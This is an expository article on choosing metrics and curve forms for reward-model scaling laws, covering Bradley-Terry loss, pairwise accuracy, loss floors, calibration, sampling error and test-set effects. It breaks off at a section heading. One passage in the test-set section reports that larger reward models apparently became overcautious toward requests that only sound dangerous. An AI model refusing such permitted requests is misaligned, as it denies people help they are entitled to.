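# Choosing metrics and functional forms for fitting reward-model scaling laws

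## What a reward-model scaling law is fitted to

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Companies that build chat assistants train reward models on human judgements and then use the scores to train the assistant, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward-model scaling law is an equation that predicts how well a reward model scores responses from its size or from the number of human judgements in its training data. To fit one, researchers train several reward models, measure each on the same test, and fit a curve to the measurements.

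### From a language model to a score

An ordinary language model turns a text into a long vector of numbers, its final hidden state, and uses that vector to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes the usual way to convert such a model into a reward model, which is to add a small linear layer that maps the hidden state at the end of the response to a single score. The rest of the network is left as it was and keeps what it learned from earlier training on large amounts of text.

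The new training data are comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the winner. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early account of this method from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with language models that offered two responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better response, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Each pick yielded one comparison.

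After training, the reward model stands in for the crowdworker. It scores the assistant's responses, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant toward higher-scoring ones. Bai and colleagues also used the scores more directly, by drawing several responses to a prompt (most often 16) and keeping the highest-scoring one.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The link between scores and labels comes from a statistical model of contests. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952; one of its older uses is rating players from match results. Write $r_w$ for the score of the response that the human preferred, $r_l$ for the score of the other, and $\Delta = r_w - r_l$ for the margin. The probability that the reward model gives to the recorded label, and the loss on that comparison,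 are

$$P = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln P = \ln\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right).$$

Suppose the preferred response scores 2.5 and the other 1.5. The margin is 1, $e^{-1}$ is 0.368, and the probability is 1/1.368, or 0.731. The loss is $-\ln 0.731$, about 0.313. If the human had picked the other response, the margin would be −1, the probability 0.269 and the loss 1.313. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would give the same results, because only the difference enters the formula. Training lowers the average of this loss over the training comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss used in a scaling law is the same average, computed over comparisons held out of training.

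A reward model with no information about which response is better minimizes its expected loss by giving both the same score. The margin is then 0, the probability is one half, and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = \ln 2$, about 0.693. This is the baseline for losses in this field, but a model can do worse. One that assigned a margin of 1 in a random direction would average (0.313 + 1.313)/2 = 0.813, so a loss above 0.693 is a sign of unjustified confidence.

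The formula also assumes that a single score per response can represent people's preferences, and no amount of scaling removes this assumption. Single scores put all responses in one order, so they can't reproduce preferences in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Fang and colleagues explain this by counting free parameters. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities among $n$ responses, but the Bradley-Terry model has only $n-1$ free parameters to describe them.

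The other common metric is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while the loss also depends on its size.

### Ladders, recipes and extrapolation

Bai and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. A set of models like this, used to fit a curve, is a scaling ladder. A ladder can also vary the amount of data. They built their data ladder with almost no extra training. Each model trained on each comparison only once, so its accuracy partway through the run was roughly what it would have reached with a smaller dataset. They kept the learning rate fixed, which makes the middle of a run easier to compare with its end.

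The recipe is everything in training other than the scaled quantity. Here, all seven models went through ordinary language-model training, then training on comparisons the team assembled from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally training on the crowdworkers' comparisons. The learning rates for the second and third stages were a tenth and a hundredth of the first stage's. A curve fitted to these models describes the effect of size under that recipe, and it could differ under another.

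Extrapolation means using the curve to predict results at a scale outside the measured range. It is the reason to fit a scaling law, since anyone interested in a size between two measured ones could train a model of that size at modest cost.

### What the pretraining laws did

The idea comes from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Like the loss above, the pretraining loss is an average negative log probability, in this case of the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss followed power laws. With plenty of data, the loss fell as the parameter count to the power −0.076, so doubling the model's size multiplied the loss by about 0.95. With a large model and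 limited data, it fell as the number of training tokens to the power −0.095.

Laws of this kind help developers decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so increasing one means reducing the other. An equation for the loss in terms of both can be used to find the combination with the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) restates their advice as using 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens when compute increases tenfold.

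Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, got a different answer from over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted, among other things,

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens, and $E$ the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. On their estimates parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a tenfold budget buys about 3.2 times as much of each. They then trained the model that their analysis recommended for the compute budget of Gopher, an existing 280-billion-parameter model. The result, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

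This tested extrapolation, since Chinchilla was more than four times larger than any model in the ladder. However, it tested only the general direction, not the exact curve. The equation above, one of the team's three estimation methods, had put the best size for that budget at 40 billion parameters, and comparing Chinchilla with Gopher cannot show whether 40 or 70 billion was right.

The reasons for the disagreement matter more for reward models than the numbers do. Hoffmann and colleagues first attribute it to Kaplan's team using one learning-rate schedule for every run, whatever its length, and so overestimating the loss of models trained on less data. They also note that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the relation bends slightly at larger sizes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes the disagreement to the earlier team extrapolating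 from the early part of training runs. It adds that about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss with a fixed amount of training compute, and that developers now train small models far past that ratio because they take less compute to run. The compute needed to run a reward model matters too, since it has to score every response that the assistant samples during training.

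### What a reward-model law would decide

For reward models, Bai and colleagues ask the practical question outright: should a developer invest in a larger dataset or in a larger model? Their answer, for the helpfulness comparisons alone, is the formula

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8\times 10^{4}},$$

with $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the comparisons adds about 1.0 percentage point of accuracy and doubling the parameters about 0.5. The ratio between the two doesn't depend on the base. To match the gain from a second batch of 80,000 comparisons, the model would have to grow about 4.4-fold. A developer who knows the price of a label and the price of compute can read off the cheaper option.

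It is less clear how far to trust that reading. The formula adds the two terms, so an extra label helps a small model as much as a large one. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), which measured four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples, found that larger models gained less from each doubling of the data, and that the gain depended heavily on the dataset. On SafeRLHF, one of the four, the gain averaged between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling depending on the model, several times the figure from the Anthropic formula. When Bai and colleagues trained on a different set of comparisons, about summaries, they could not find a simple trend with size.

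A more accurate judge also does not necessarily train a better assistant. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that write out a verdict instead of returning a score. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test, but judges that answered directly trained the better creative-writing model in seven of eight matched settings. A learned model evaluated the trained models, and a small check with a different learned evaluator was inconclusive, so the reversal may not hold for human readers. Even so, the result makes accuracy an unsafe proxy for the quality of the trained model.

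Some researchers directly model the true reward gained by optimising an assistant against a reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), this gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is a cap on how far the optimised assistant may drift from the original. If the formula is taken at face value and the cap is not binding, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 12%. The rest of the methods question concerns laws for the reward model itself, which are fitted to its agreement with labels it has not trained on.

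### Where reward models differ from pretraining

*WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, starts from the language-model scaling laws and reports similar ones for preference modelling. Three things about reward models make it harder to apply the pretraining method unchanged.

Preference labels are noisy. Text also has some irreducible unpredictability (the $E$ in Hoffmann's equation), but a preference label is one person's opinion, and other people often disagree with it. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, on a sample of about 320 comparisons. This disagreement sets a loss floor above zero and an accuracy ceiling below 100%. An uninformed model starts at a loss of 0.693, so a scaling law can only describe improvement between that value and the floor.

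Reward models also have far fewer labels to fit. The Anthropic team's main dataset held about 140,000 comparisons, each with one binary label, against Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. The range of dataset sizes matters as much as the total. Kaplan's datasets covered a factor of a thousand, or ten doublings, while going from 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons is fewer than three. *WorldPM* reaches 15 million by collecting preferences from public forums, but these are a different kind of label. Small datasets also lead to overfitting. Hoffmann and colleagues could use the training loss to estimate the test loss because their models almost never saw the same text twice. Reward-model developers need a separate test set, and Lambert reports that they usually stop after one pass over the data.

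Finally, a reward model starts from a pretrained checkpoint. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's models began with random weights, so parameters and tokens accounted for most of the differences between them. The 0.6B and 14B members of a model family differ in pretraining as well as size, and the size axis of a reward-model law combines both effects. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge this about their own ladder, even though every model in it comes from the Qwen3 family. The starting checkpoint may also change the shape of the data curve. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty's (2025) survey of more than 50 studies, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, describes work in which fine-tuning improves slowly at first and follows a power law only later, so a ladder of small datasets could fall entirely within the slow phase.

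Fitting a law under these conditions requires several choices, and their order matters. The first is the metric, held-out loss or pairwise accuracy, because it determines what the results can measure. The second is the set of test comparisons, since the same models can improve steadily on one set and hardly at all on another. The third is the curve, which can be a straight line in the logarithm of scale or some form of power law. The range of model sizes then determines whether the measurements can distinguish between those curves. The training recipe has to stay comparable across model sizes, or the fit will mix the effect of size with the effect of tuning. The last step is to fit the constants, estimate their uncertainty, and check the curve against a larger model left out of the fit.

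## Held-out loss or pairwise accuracy

Each model on a scaling ladder is evaluated on held-out comparisons by either its average Bradley-Terry loss or its pairwise accuracy. The loss is safer to fit, provided each model is first corrected for the overall size of its scores. Accuracy is easier to read and closer to some uses of a reward model, so it should appear alongside the loss. Accuracy alone can mislead, though, because it can stay flat while a model improves or jump when the underlying change is gradual.

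### What accuracy leaves out

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses a definition of pairwise accuracy that gives half credit for ties, so a model that scores every response the same gets 50%. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison counts as correct exactly when the predicted probability of the recorded label is above 0.5. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 therefore earn the same credit.

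Those two predictions differ in how often they are right. *CAMEL* (2026) studied a judge model that answers with a verdict, A or B, and measured its confidence as the absolute difference between the two verdicts' log probabilities. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, that difference is the size of the margin. Accuracy increased sharply with confidence. *WildReward* (2026) reports the same pattern for a reward model trained on real users' conversations. Keeping only the comparisons with margins of at least 0.2, about half of the total, raised accuracy to 87%.

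We can roughly measure this information. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on about 100,000 comparisons and tested them on 11,535 others. Their standard Bradley-Terry model had an accuracy of 73.6% and a loss of 0.514. A model with the same accuracy and the same size of margin on every comparison would have a loss of at least 0.577. The standard model's loss is 0.063 lower because its margins tend to be larger where it is more likely to be right.

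### The loss floor

Take one comparison between responses A and B, and suppose that a share $p$ of the people who might label it prefer A. The reward model gives A a probability $q$. The label favours A with probability $p$, so the expected loss is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Adding and subtracting $p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ splits this into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)}_{H(p)}\;+\;\underbrace{p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

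$H(p)$ is the entropy of the label. It depends only on the people, and it runs from zero when they all agree to 0.693 when they split evenly. The other part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probability is from the true one. It is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which is about detecting careless annotators, uses the same identity in the form of KL divergence equals cross-entropy minus entropy. Averaging over the test set gives

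$$\text{expected loss}=\underbrace{\text{mean of }H(p_i)}_{\text{loss floor}}+\underbrace{\text{mean of }\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)}_{\text{excess loss}}.$$

More data or a larger model can reduce only the excess loss. A fitted curve that sends total loss toward zero must eventually be wrong, unless the annotators never disagree.

Suppose 75% of people prefer A. A model with a margin of 0.41 gives A a probability of 0.6 and has an expected loss of 0.612, of which 0.562 is the floor and 0.050 is excess. Raising the margin to 1.10 brings the probability to 0.75, matching the share of people who prefer A, and reduces the excess to zero. Raising it further to 2 increases the loss to 0.627 because the model then understates how much people disagree.

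No model can have an expected loss below the floor, so any model's held-out loss also gives an upper bound on the floor, up to sampling error. Lin and colleagues' best model reached 0.511, so the floor on their test set is at most about 0.511. Similarly, any model's held-out accuracy gives a lower bound on the accuracy ceiling.

Researchers were comparing the loss of reward models with a lower bound before they applied reward modeling to chat assistants. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) plotted the training loss of reward models for video games against the average entropy of their labels. A label marking two clips of play as equally good had an entropy of 0.693, and every other label counted as having zero entropy. The loss was 50% to 100% above the bound in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and more than four times the bound in Enduro, a driving game.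 The Enduro model still learned the events that mattered, such as crashes. It did not learn the synthetic annotator's preferences between nearly identical clips that differed by a single point. A loss far above the bound can therefore come from distinctions the model doesn't need to make.

For some sets of preferences, the excess loss cannot reach zero at any scale. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 75% to 25%. As Fang and colleagues point out about cycles, the three score margins must add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. The floor is 0.562, but the lowest loss any scores can achieve is 0.693, when all three are equal. Similarly, the best ordering is right 58.3% of the time, against an accuracy ceiling of 75%. If real preferences contain many cycles, then as ordinary reward models scale, their loss will level off above the entropy of the labels. This is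 one reason to be cautious about fixing the floor in advance rather than fitting it.

### The accuracy ceiling and annotator agreement

When a share $p$ of raters prefers A in a comparison, a model is right with probability $p$ if it ranks A higher and $1-p$ if it ranks B higher. The accuracy ceiling is therefore the average of $\max(p,1-p)$ over the test set.

Annotator disagreement sets both the accuracy ceiling and the loss floor, but you can't generally calculate either one from the other, or from the rate at which two annotators agree. Two people drawn at random agree on a comparison with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The table gives all three quantities for some invented test sets.

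| Test set | Accuracy ceiling | Agreement between two annotators | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison has $p=0.75$ | 75% | 62.5% | 0.562 |
| Half have $p=0.95$, half $p=0.55$ | 75% | 70.5% | 0.443 |
| A quarter have $p=1$, the rest $p=0.5$ | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.520 |

Neither the ceiling nor the agreement rate alone determines the floor. The top two sets have the same ceiling but very different floors, and the top and bottom sets have the same agreement rate but different floors and ceilings.

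The set that mixes easy and hard comparisons also shows how accuracy can hide room for improvement. A model that ranks every pair the way the majority does, with a margin of 1.10 each time, is at the 75% ceiling, so its accuracy cannot improve. But its loss of 0.562 is 0.119 above the floor, because it is underconfident on the easy half and overconfident on the hard half. Real data seem to be closer to this mixture than to the uniform set. Lin and colleagues split their test comparisons in two according to a separate predictor's estimate of how clear the preference was. Their standard reward model was right on 57% of the less clear half and 90% of the clearer half.

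Agreement does narrow the range of possible floors considerably. For an agreement rate $a$, the floor must lie between $2(1-a)\ln 2$ and the entropy of a uniform set with $p=\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\right)$. At 62.5% agreement, the floor is between 0.520 and 0.562, the two values in the table. If we know only that the ceiling is 75%, the floor could be anywhere from 0.347 to 0.562. If a developer can measure only one of the two, agreement is more useful.

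Bai and colleagues measured 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, which gives a loss floor between 0.513 and 0.557 and an accuracy ceiling between 63% and 75.5%. These ranges are less precise than they look, because the formulas assume two people from the same pool, whereas researchers and crowdworkers may have systematically different tastes. The sample of about 320 comparisons also has a standard error of 2.7 points, which by itself widens the range for the floor to roughly 0.48 to 0.59. The ceiling can never be below the agreement rate and is usually above it, so a reward model with 72% accuracy on labels with 63% agreement has predicted the majority view better than one random person predicts another, but it has not surpassed human judgement.

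Collecting several labels per comparison allows a direct estimate of the floor, but treating the observed label shares as the true probabilities makes the estimate much too low. Suppose every comparison has $p=0.75$ and gets two labels. Each comparison then has an estimated entropy of either zero (the labels agree) or 0.693 (they differ), and the average is 0.260, while the real floor is 0.562. With five labels each, the same method gives about 0.442. The bias arises because small groups often agree by chance, and the method counts this as certainty. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this problem for emotion and related labels, using estimators designed for small numbers of annotators. It reports ranges, such as 0.206 to 0.261 for the irreducible ambiguity of irony labels. It also treats a model that appears to beat the ceiling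 as a sign that the estimate may be wrong, not as superhuman performance. The same rule makes sense for a reward model whose loss falls clearly below the estimated floor.

The Brier score, which Lin and colleagues also report, avoids this difficulty. It is the average of $(1-P)^2$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Its floor is the average of $p(1-p)$, which equals half the disagreement rate, so two labels per comparison are enough to estimate the floor without bias. However, the published scaling laws for language models use the log loss, so a fit to the Brier score would be harder to compare with them.

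### Correcting for the scale of the scores

Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, but multiplying every score by a constant changes the loss. Suppose that a model is right on 70% of comparisons and that all its margins have size $m$. Its loss is

$$\ln(1+e^{-m})+0.3\,m.$$

The loss is 0.611 at $m=0.85$, about the lowest value possible for a model of this kind. At $m=1.8$ it is 0.693, the same as for a model that assigns probability 0.5 to every pair, and at $m=3$ it is 0.949. All three models rank every pair the same way, so their accuracy is identical.

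A model's margins can grow during training for reasons unrelated to how well it ranks new comparisons. Once it ranks nearly all its training pairs correctly, scaling up all its scores lowers the training loss further. Margins also depend on other parts of the training recipe. Lin and colleagues trained some models on softened labels, which set the probability that the preferred response wins somewhat below one. Compared with ordinary labels, these shrank the average margin by 10% to 18% and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Margins also vary between runs. Three runs of the standard model that differed only in their random seed had average margins of 1.45, 1.57 and 1.46.

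Across a ladder of model sizes, these effects could be mistaken for scaling or cancel it out. Suppose the larger models have the same 70% accuracy as the smaller ones, but their margins are 50% too big. Their loss would be about 0.629 instead of 0.611. In Lin and colleagues' results, one point of accuracy corresponds to roughly 0.015 of loss, so the scale error is equivalent to a little over one point. That is enough to hide the gain from about two doublings of model size under Bai and colleagues' log-linear formula for accuracy.

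The fix is to refit one number per model. Set aside some comparisons that are neither in the training data nor in the test set, and find the factor $s$ that gives the lowest loss on them:

$$\hat s=\arg\min_{s>0}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(1+e^{-s\Delta_i}\right).$$

Then multiply the test margins by $\hat s$ and compute the loss. Because $s$ is positive, no margin changes sign and accuracy stays as it was. In the example above, the model with margins of 3 gets a factor of 0.28, and its loss drops from 0.949 to 0.611. Lin and colleagues did this with 11,026 calibration comparisons, whose prompts did not overlap with those of the 11,535 test comparisons. (They divided by a "temperature", which is $1/s$.)

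Fitting $s$ on separate data prevents overfitting to the test set, although the risk is small for a single number. Fitting it on the test set would lower the loss by roughly $1/(2n)$, or 0.0003 on 2,000 comparisons. It matters more that the calibration comparisons resemble the test comparisons. A factor fitted on casual chat may be wrong for mathematics, and the measured loss would then include a scale error that calibration was meant to remove.

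*WildReward* fitted both a factor and an offset on half of a benchmark and checked the result on the other half. The average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy was below 3%. Leaving the offset out is better for a scaling law. With an offset, the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A no longer sum to one, so the result would depend on which response came first.

One factor cannot correct every calibration error. If a model is overconfident on code and underconfident on safety questions, the refitted loss will still be above the floor, as it should be, since the error reflects something the model has not learned. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticises Bradley-Terry scores in general as uncalibrated and lacking a probabilistic interpretation. That is fair for a single score, which has no absolute meaning, but less fair for margins,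 which training ties directly to probabilities. Those probabilities are still not guaranteed to stay accurate on new data, and published evidence of their accuracy can be selective. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of all the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, but reports results only for the ten best-calibrated.

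### How far the two metrics disagree in practice

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes accuracy as the primary way of evaluating reward models, and papers that give both metrics for the same models are harder to find. Lin and colleagues' results are useful here because they cover 20 configurations (five training objectives with four kinds of label), each averaged over three runs and rescaled as described above.

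Held-out loss and pairwise accuracy agree at a coarse level. Twelve configurations have losses between 0.511 and 0.517 and accuracies between 73.4% and 73.8%. The other eight are worse on both metrics, with losses of 0.529 to 0.534 and accuracies of 72.3% to 72.7%. The best and worst configurations are the same under both metrics.

Within the better group, accuracy and loss rank the models less consistently. Two models tie at 73.60% accuracy but have losses of 0.514 and 0.517. Another has the second-highest accuracy, 73.75%, but only the eighth-lowest loss of the twelve. These gaps are probably too small to mean anything. When Lin and colleagues tested differences in loss between two kinds of label, the confidence intervals included zero. Still, the steps between neighbouring models on a ladder can be just as small, so the choice of metric could change the shape of a fitted curve. The table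 has only the rescaled losses, so it can't be used to measure how much worse the disagreement would be without rescaling.

*WorldPM* plots held-out loss and pairwise accuracy for the same models. Its headline scaling results use the raw loss, and the paper notes that refitting the scale gives lower values, so the scale was somewhat off in those results. On some test sets the 7B model's loss rises with more data, which could come from worse rankings or from margins that have grown too large. On the subjective test sets, more training data brought no improvement even with the scale refitted, so a poorly fitted scale doesn't explain that result.

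### Jumps that come from the metric

Accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero. If many comparisons in a test set have similar margins, they cross at about the same scale, and accuracy jumps even if every margin has been growing steadily.

Suppose a test pairs polished but wrong answers with plain correct ones, and small models score the polished answers higher. Suppose also that the average margin grows by 0.2 with each step up in model size and that all annotators agree on the labels. The table compares a narrow test, where individual margins have a standard deviation of 0.1, with a broad one, where the standard deviation is 1.

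| Average margin | Accuracy, narrow test | Loss, narrow test | Accuracy, broad test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0% | 0.91 | 34% |
| −0.2 | 2% | 0.80 | 42% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 0.60 | 58% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.51 | 66% |

On the narrow test, accuracy is flat for one step, rises by 96 points over the next two, and is then flat again, while the loss falls by about 0.1 at each step. On the broad test, accuracy rises smoothly because some margins cross zero at every step. Sudden jumps should therefore be more common on small, specialised test sets than on large, mixed ones.

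The idea comes from a debate about "emergent abilities", tasks on which small language models fail completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from metrics that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored the same outputs with a smoother metric, performance improved gradually. In response, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics.

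Results from reward models partly support both sides. The table above shows that a jump in accuracy alone is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. But *WorldPM* reports different trends across test sets, including some where larger models improved and small ones did not. These trends appear in the Bradley-Terry loss, which has no threshold at zero. It is worth checking the average margin or the loss before interpreting a jump in accuracy. A single curve fitted across such a jump will have constants that depend mainly on where the jump fell.

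Accuracy can also flatten because almost no errors remain. *WorldPM* discounts small declines on one chat benchmark because accuracy there was already above 97%. The loss can still fall in such cases, as margins with the correct sign move closer to their correct size.

### Sampling error

If a model's accuracy is $a$ on $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At 72% accuracy on 2,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point, so a 95% interval extends about two points in each direction. This is large compared with the effects that scaling laws for accuracy try to measure. For example, Bai and colleagues' formula implies a gain of about half a point per doubling of model size.

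Testing every model on the same comparisons makes differences in accuracy much easier to detect. Suppose two models are both about 72% accurate, and each is tested on its own set of 2,000 comparisons. The difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 1.4 points. If they share a test set, only the comparisons that exactly one model gets right contribute to the difference. If these make up 10% of the set, the standard error falls to about $\sqrt{0.10/2000}$, or 0.7 points. Detecting a half-point difference at two standard errors takes about 16,000 shared comparisons, against roughly 64,000 per model with separate sets.

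With 2,000 shared comparisons, an accuracy difference in this example depends on only 200 of them. A difference in loss uses all 2,000, since nearly every margin changes at least a little between two models, so the loss will often be more precise for neighbouring models on a ladder. However, one very bad prediction can distort the mean loss. A single comparison with a margin of 10 in the wrong direction adds 0.005 to the mean over 2,000 comparisons, about as much as a third of a point of accuracy. Refitting the scale reduces this effect by shrinking the margins of overconfident models. It also helps to check whether a few comparisons, perhaps mislabelled ones, account for a difference.

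The simple formula assumes independent comparisons, but preference data usually violate this assumption. In Lin and colleagues' main test set, 22,561 comparisons came from only 12,554 prompts. They therefore computed intervals by resampling whole prompts and training seeds, using the same draws for every model. Resampling seeds matters because a larger test set cannot remove variation between training runs. Three runs of their standard model, differing only in seed, scored 74.3%, 74.9% and 74.6%.

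When accuracy doesn't rise steadily with model size, the cause is hard to identify without this kind of information. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports average accuracy over four benchmarks of 70.4% for a 7B model, 72.6% for 14B, 74.2% for 32B and 73.1% for 72B. Compared with the 32B model, the 72B model scored about two points lower on three benchmarks and 1.2 points higher on the fourth. The overall drop could come from sampling error, variation between runs, a recipe that suited the largest model badly, or a real limit. One accuracy figure per model is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

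### The best case for accuracy

Accuracy is easy to explain, and most published results use it, so for many existing models it is the only metric available. But interpreting it requires knowing the highest accuracy possible on the test set. A measured accuracy of 70% means that the model puts 90% of the pairs in the majority's order if every comparison has $p=0.75$, but only 70% if annotators never disagree.

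The stronger argument for pairwise accuracy is that best-of-N selection doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Best-of-N, which Bai and colleagues used, keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, and multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change which response that is. Earlier theory found best-of-N to be suboptimal, but it measured a reward model's error as the squared difference between its scores and the true rewards, which does change with scale. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) object to this mismatch and instead measure error as the probability that the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two sampled responses is better, counting ties as half. They prove that if this error is small and N is well chosen, best-of-N is optimal for the win rate, the share of times its response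 beats a reference response.

This error is almost one minus the pairwise accuracy, so the theorem gives some reason to fit accuracy, but three details weaken the case. First, the error measures disagreement with the true ordering of responses, whereas benchmark accuracy measures agreement with noisy labels. Second, the error is measured on responses sampled from the model that best-of-N draws on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* makes a similar point about training: benchmark accuracy may mislead if the assistant's own outputs look different from the benchmark's. (A loss measured on the same benchmark would mislead in the same way.) Third, the guarantee covers only the win rate. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not ensure a high average true reward, because a reward model may misorder the few pairs whose true rewards differ most.

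Their objection to squared error also applies to the raw Bradley-Terry loss, which changes with the scale of the scores. Refitting the scale removes this problem, because multiplying a model's scores by any positive number then leaves the loss unchanged. Accuracy still has a slight advantage, because any transformation that keeps the scores in order, such as cubing them, leaves it unchanged but can change the refitted loss.

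When reinforcement learning trains the assistant, the sizes of the margins matter again. *WorldPM* uses an algorithm that takes a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes the overall scale but keeps the relative gaps between responses, which determine how strongly the training pushes toward one response over another. Accuracy does not depend on the size of those gaps, so the refitted loss is better suited to reward models meant for this kind of training.

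## Which comparisons to test on

Whether a scaling law appears can depend on the choice of test comparisons. In the clearest published case, *WorldPM*, the loss falls on some tests and stays flat or rises on others. A developer should test on comparisons between responses like those the reward model will have to score.

### What WorldPM measured

The Qwen team built about 15 million comparisons from votes on StackExchange. For each question, they sampled two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker had accepted the answer) and labelled the higher one as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these comparisons in a single pass, with the same learning rate and batch size throughout, and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 outside test sets as the models saw more training data.

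| Kind of test | Test sets | What decides the label | Loss as training data grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | RM-Bench chat, OffsetBias, LLMBar | One response has an inserted error, or is off-topic or incomplete | Falls at all three sizes |
| Verifiable answers | MATH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MBPP-Plus, HumanEvalPack, IFEval | A known answer or an automatic check | Falls on all six at 72B, weakly on some at 7B, on none at 1.5B |
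| Taste | Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2, RMB helpfulness | Website users, trained annotators, GPT-4 | Levels off early or rises at every size |

The 7B model's loss rose with more data on two of the harder verifiable-answer tests, HumanEvalPack (code) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). A developer with only the 7B results would conclude from GPQA that more comparisons do harm, and from OffsetBias that they are worth buying. On the taste tests, the 1.5B model differed clearly from the other two, but the 7B and 72B models did not differ notably from each other.

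The safety tests, which are not among the 12, show a fourth pattern. On RMB's harmlessness comparisons, the loss fell for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model, roughly the reverse of the verifiable-answer results. The team attributes this to larger models trained on more data becoming too cautious about requests that only sound dangerous. Consistent with this explanation, the loss on actually harmful requests fell and then levelled off.

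*WorldPM* calls the falling losses power laws, but it gives no exponent, constants or measure of fit for any of them. Its evidence is a set of plots with a logarithmic data axis, on which a shallow power law and a log-linear curve look almost the same. The paper itself uses both descriptions, since it also says the training loss falls logarithmically. The 72B model's training loss also dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million comparisons, which neither curve would predict. The plots are good evidence about which tests improve with scale, but they aren't enough to predict the loss at 150 million comparisons.

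### Length and style

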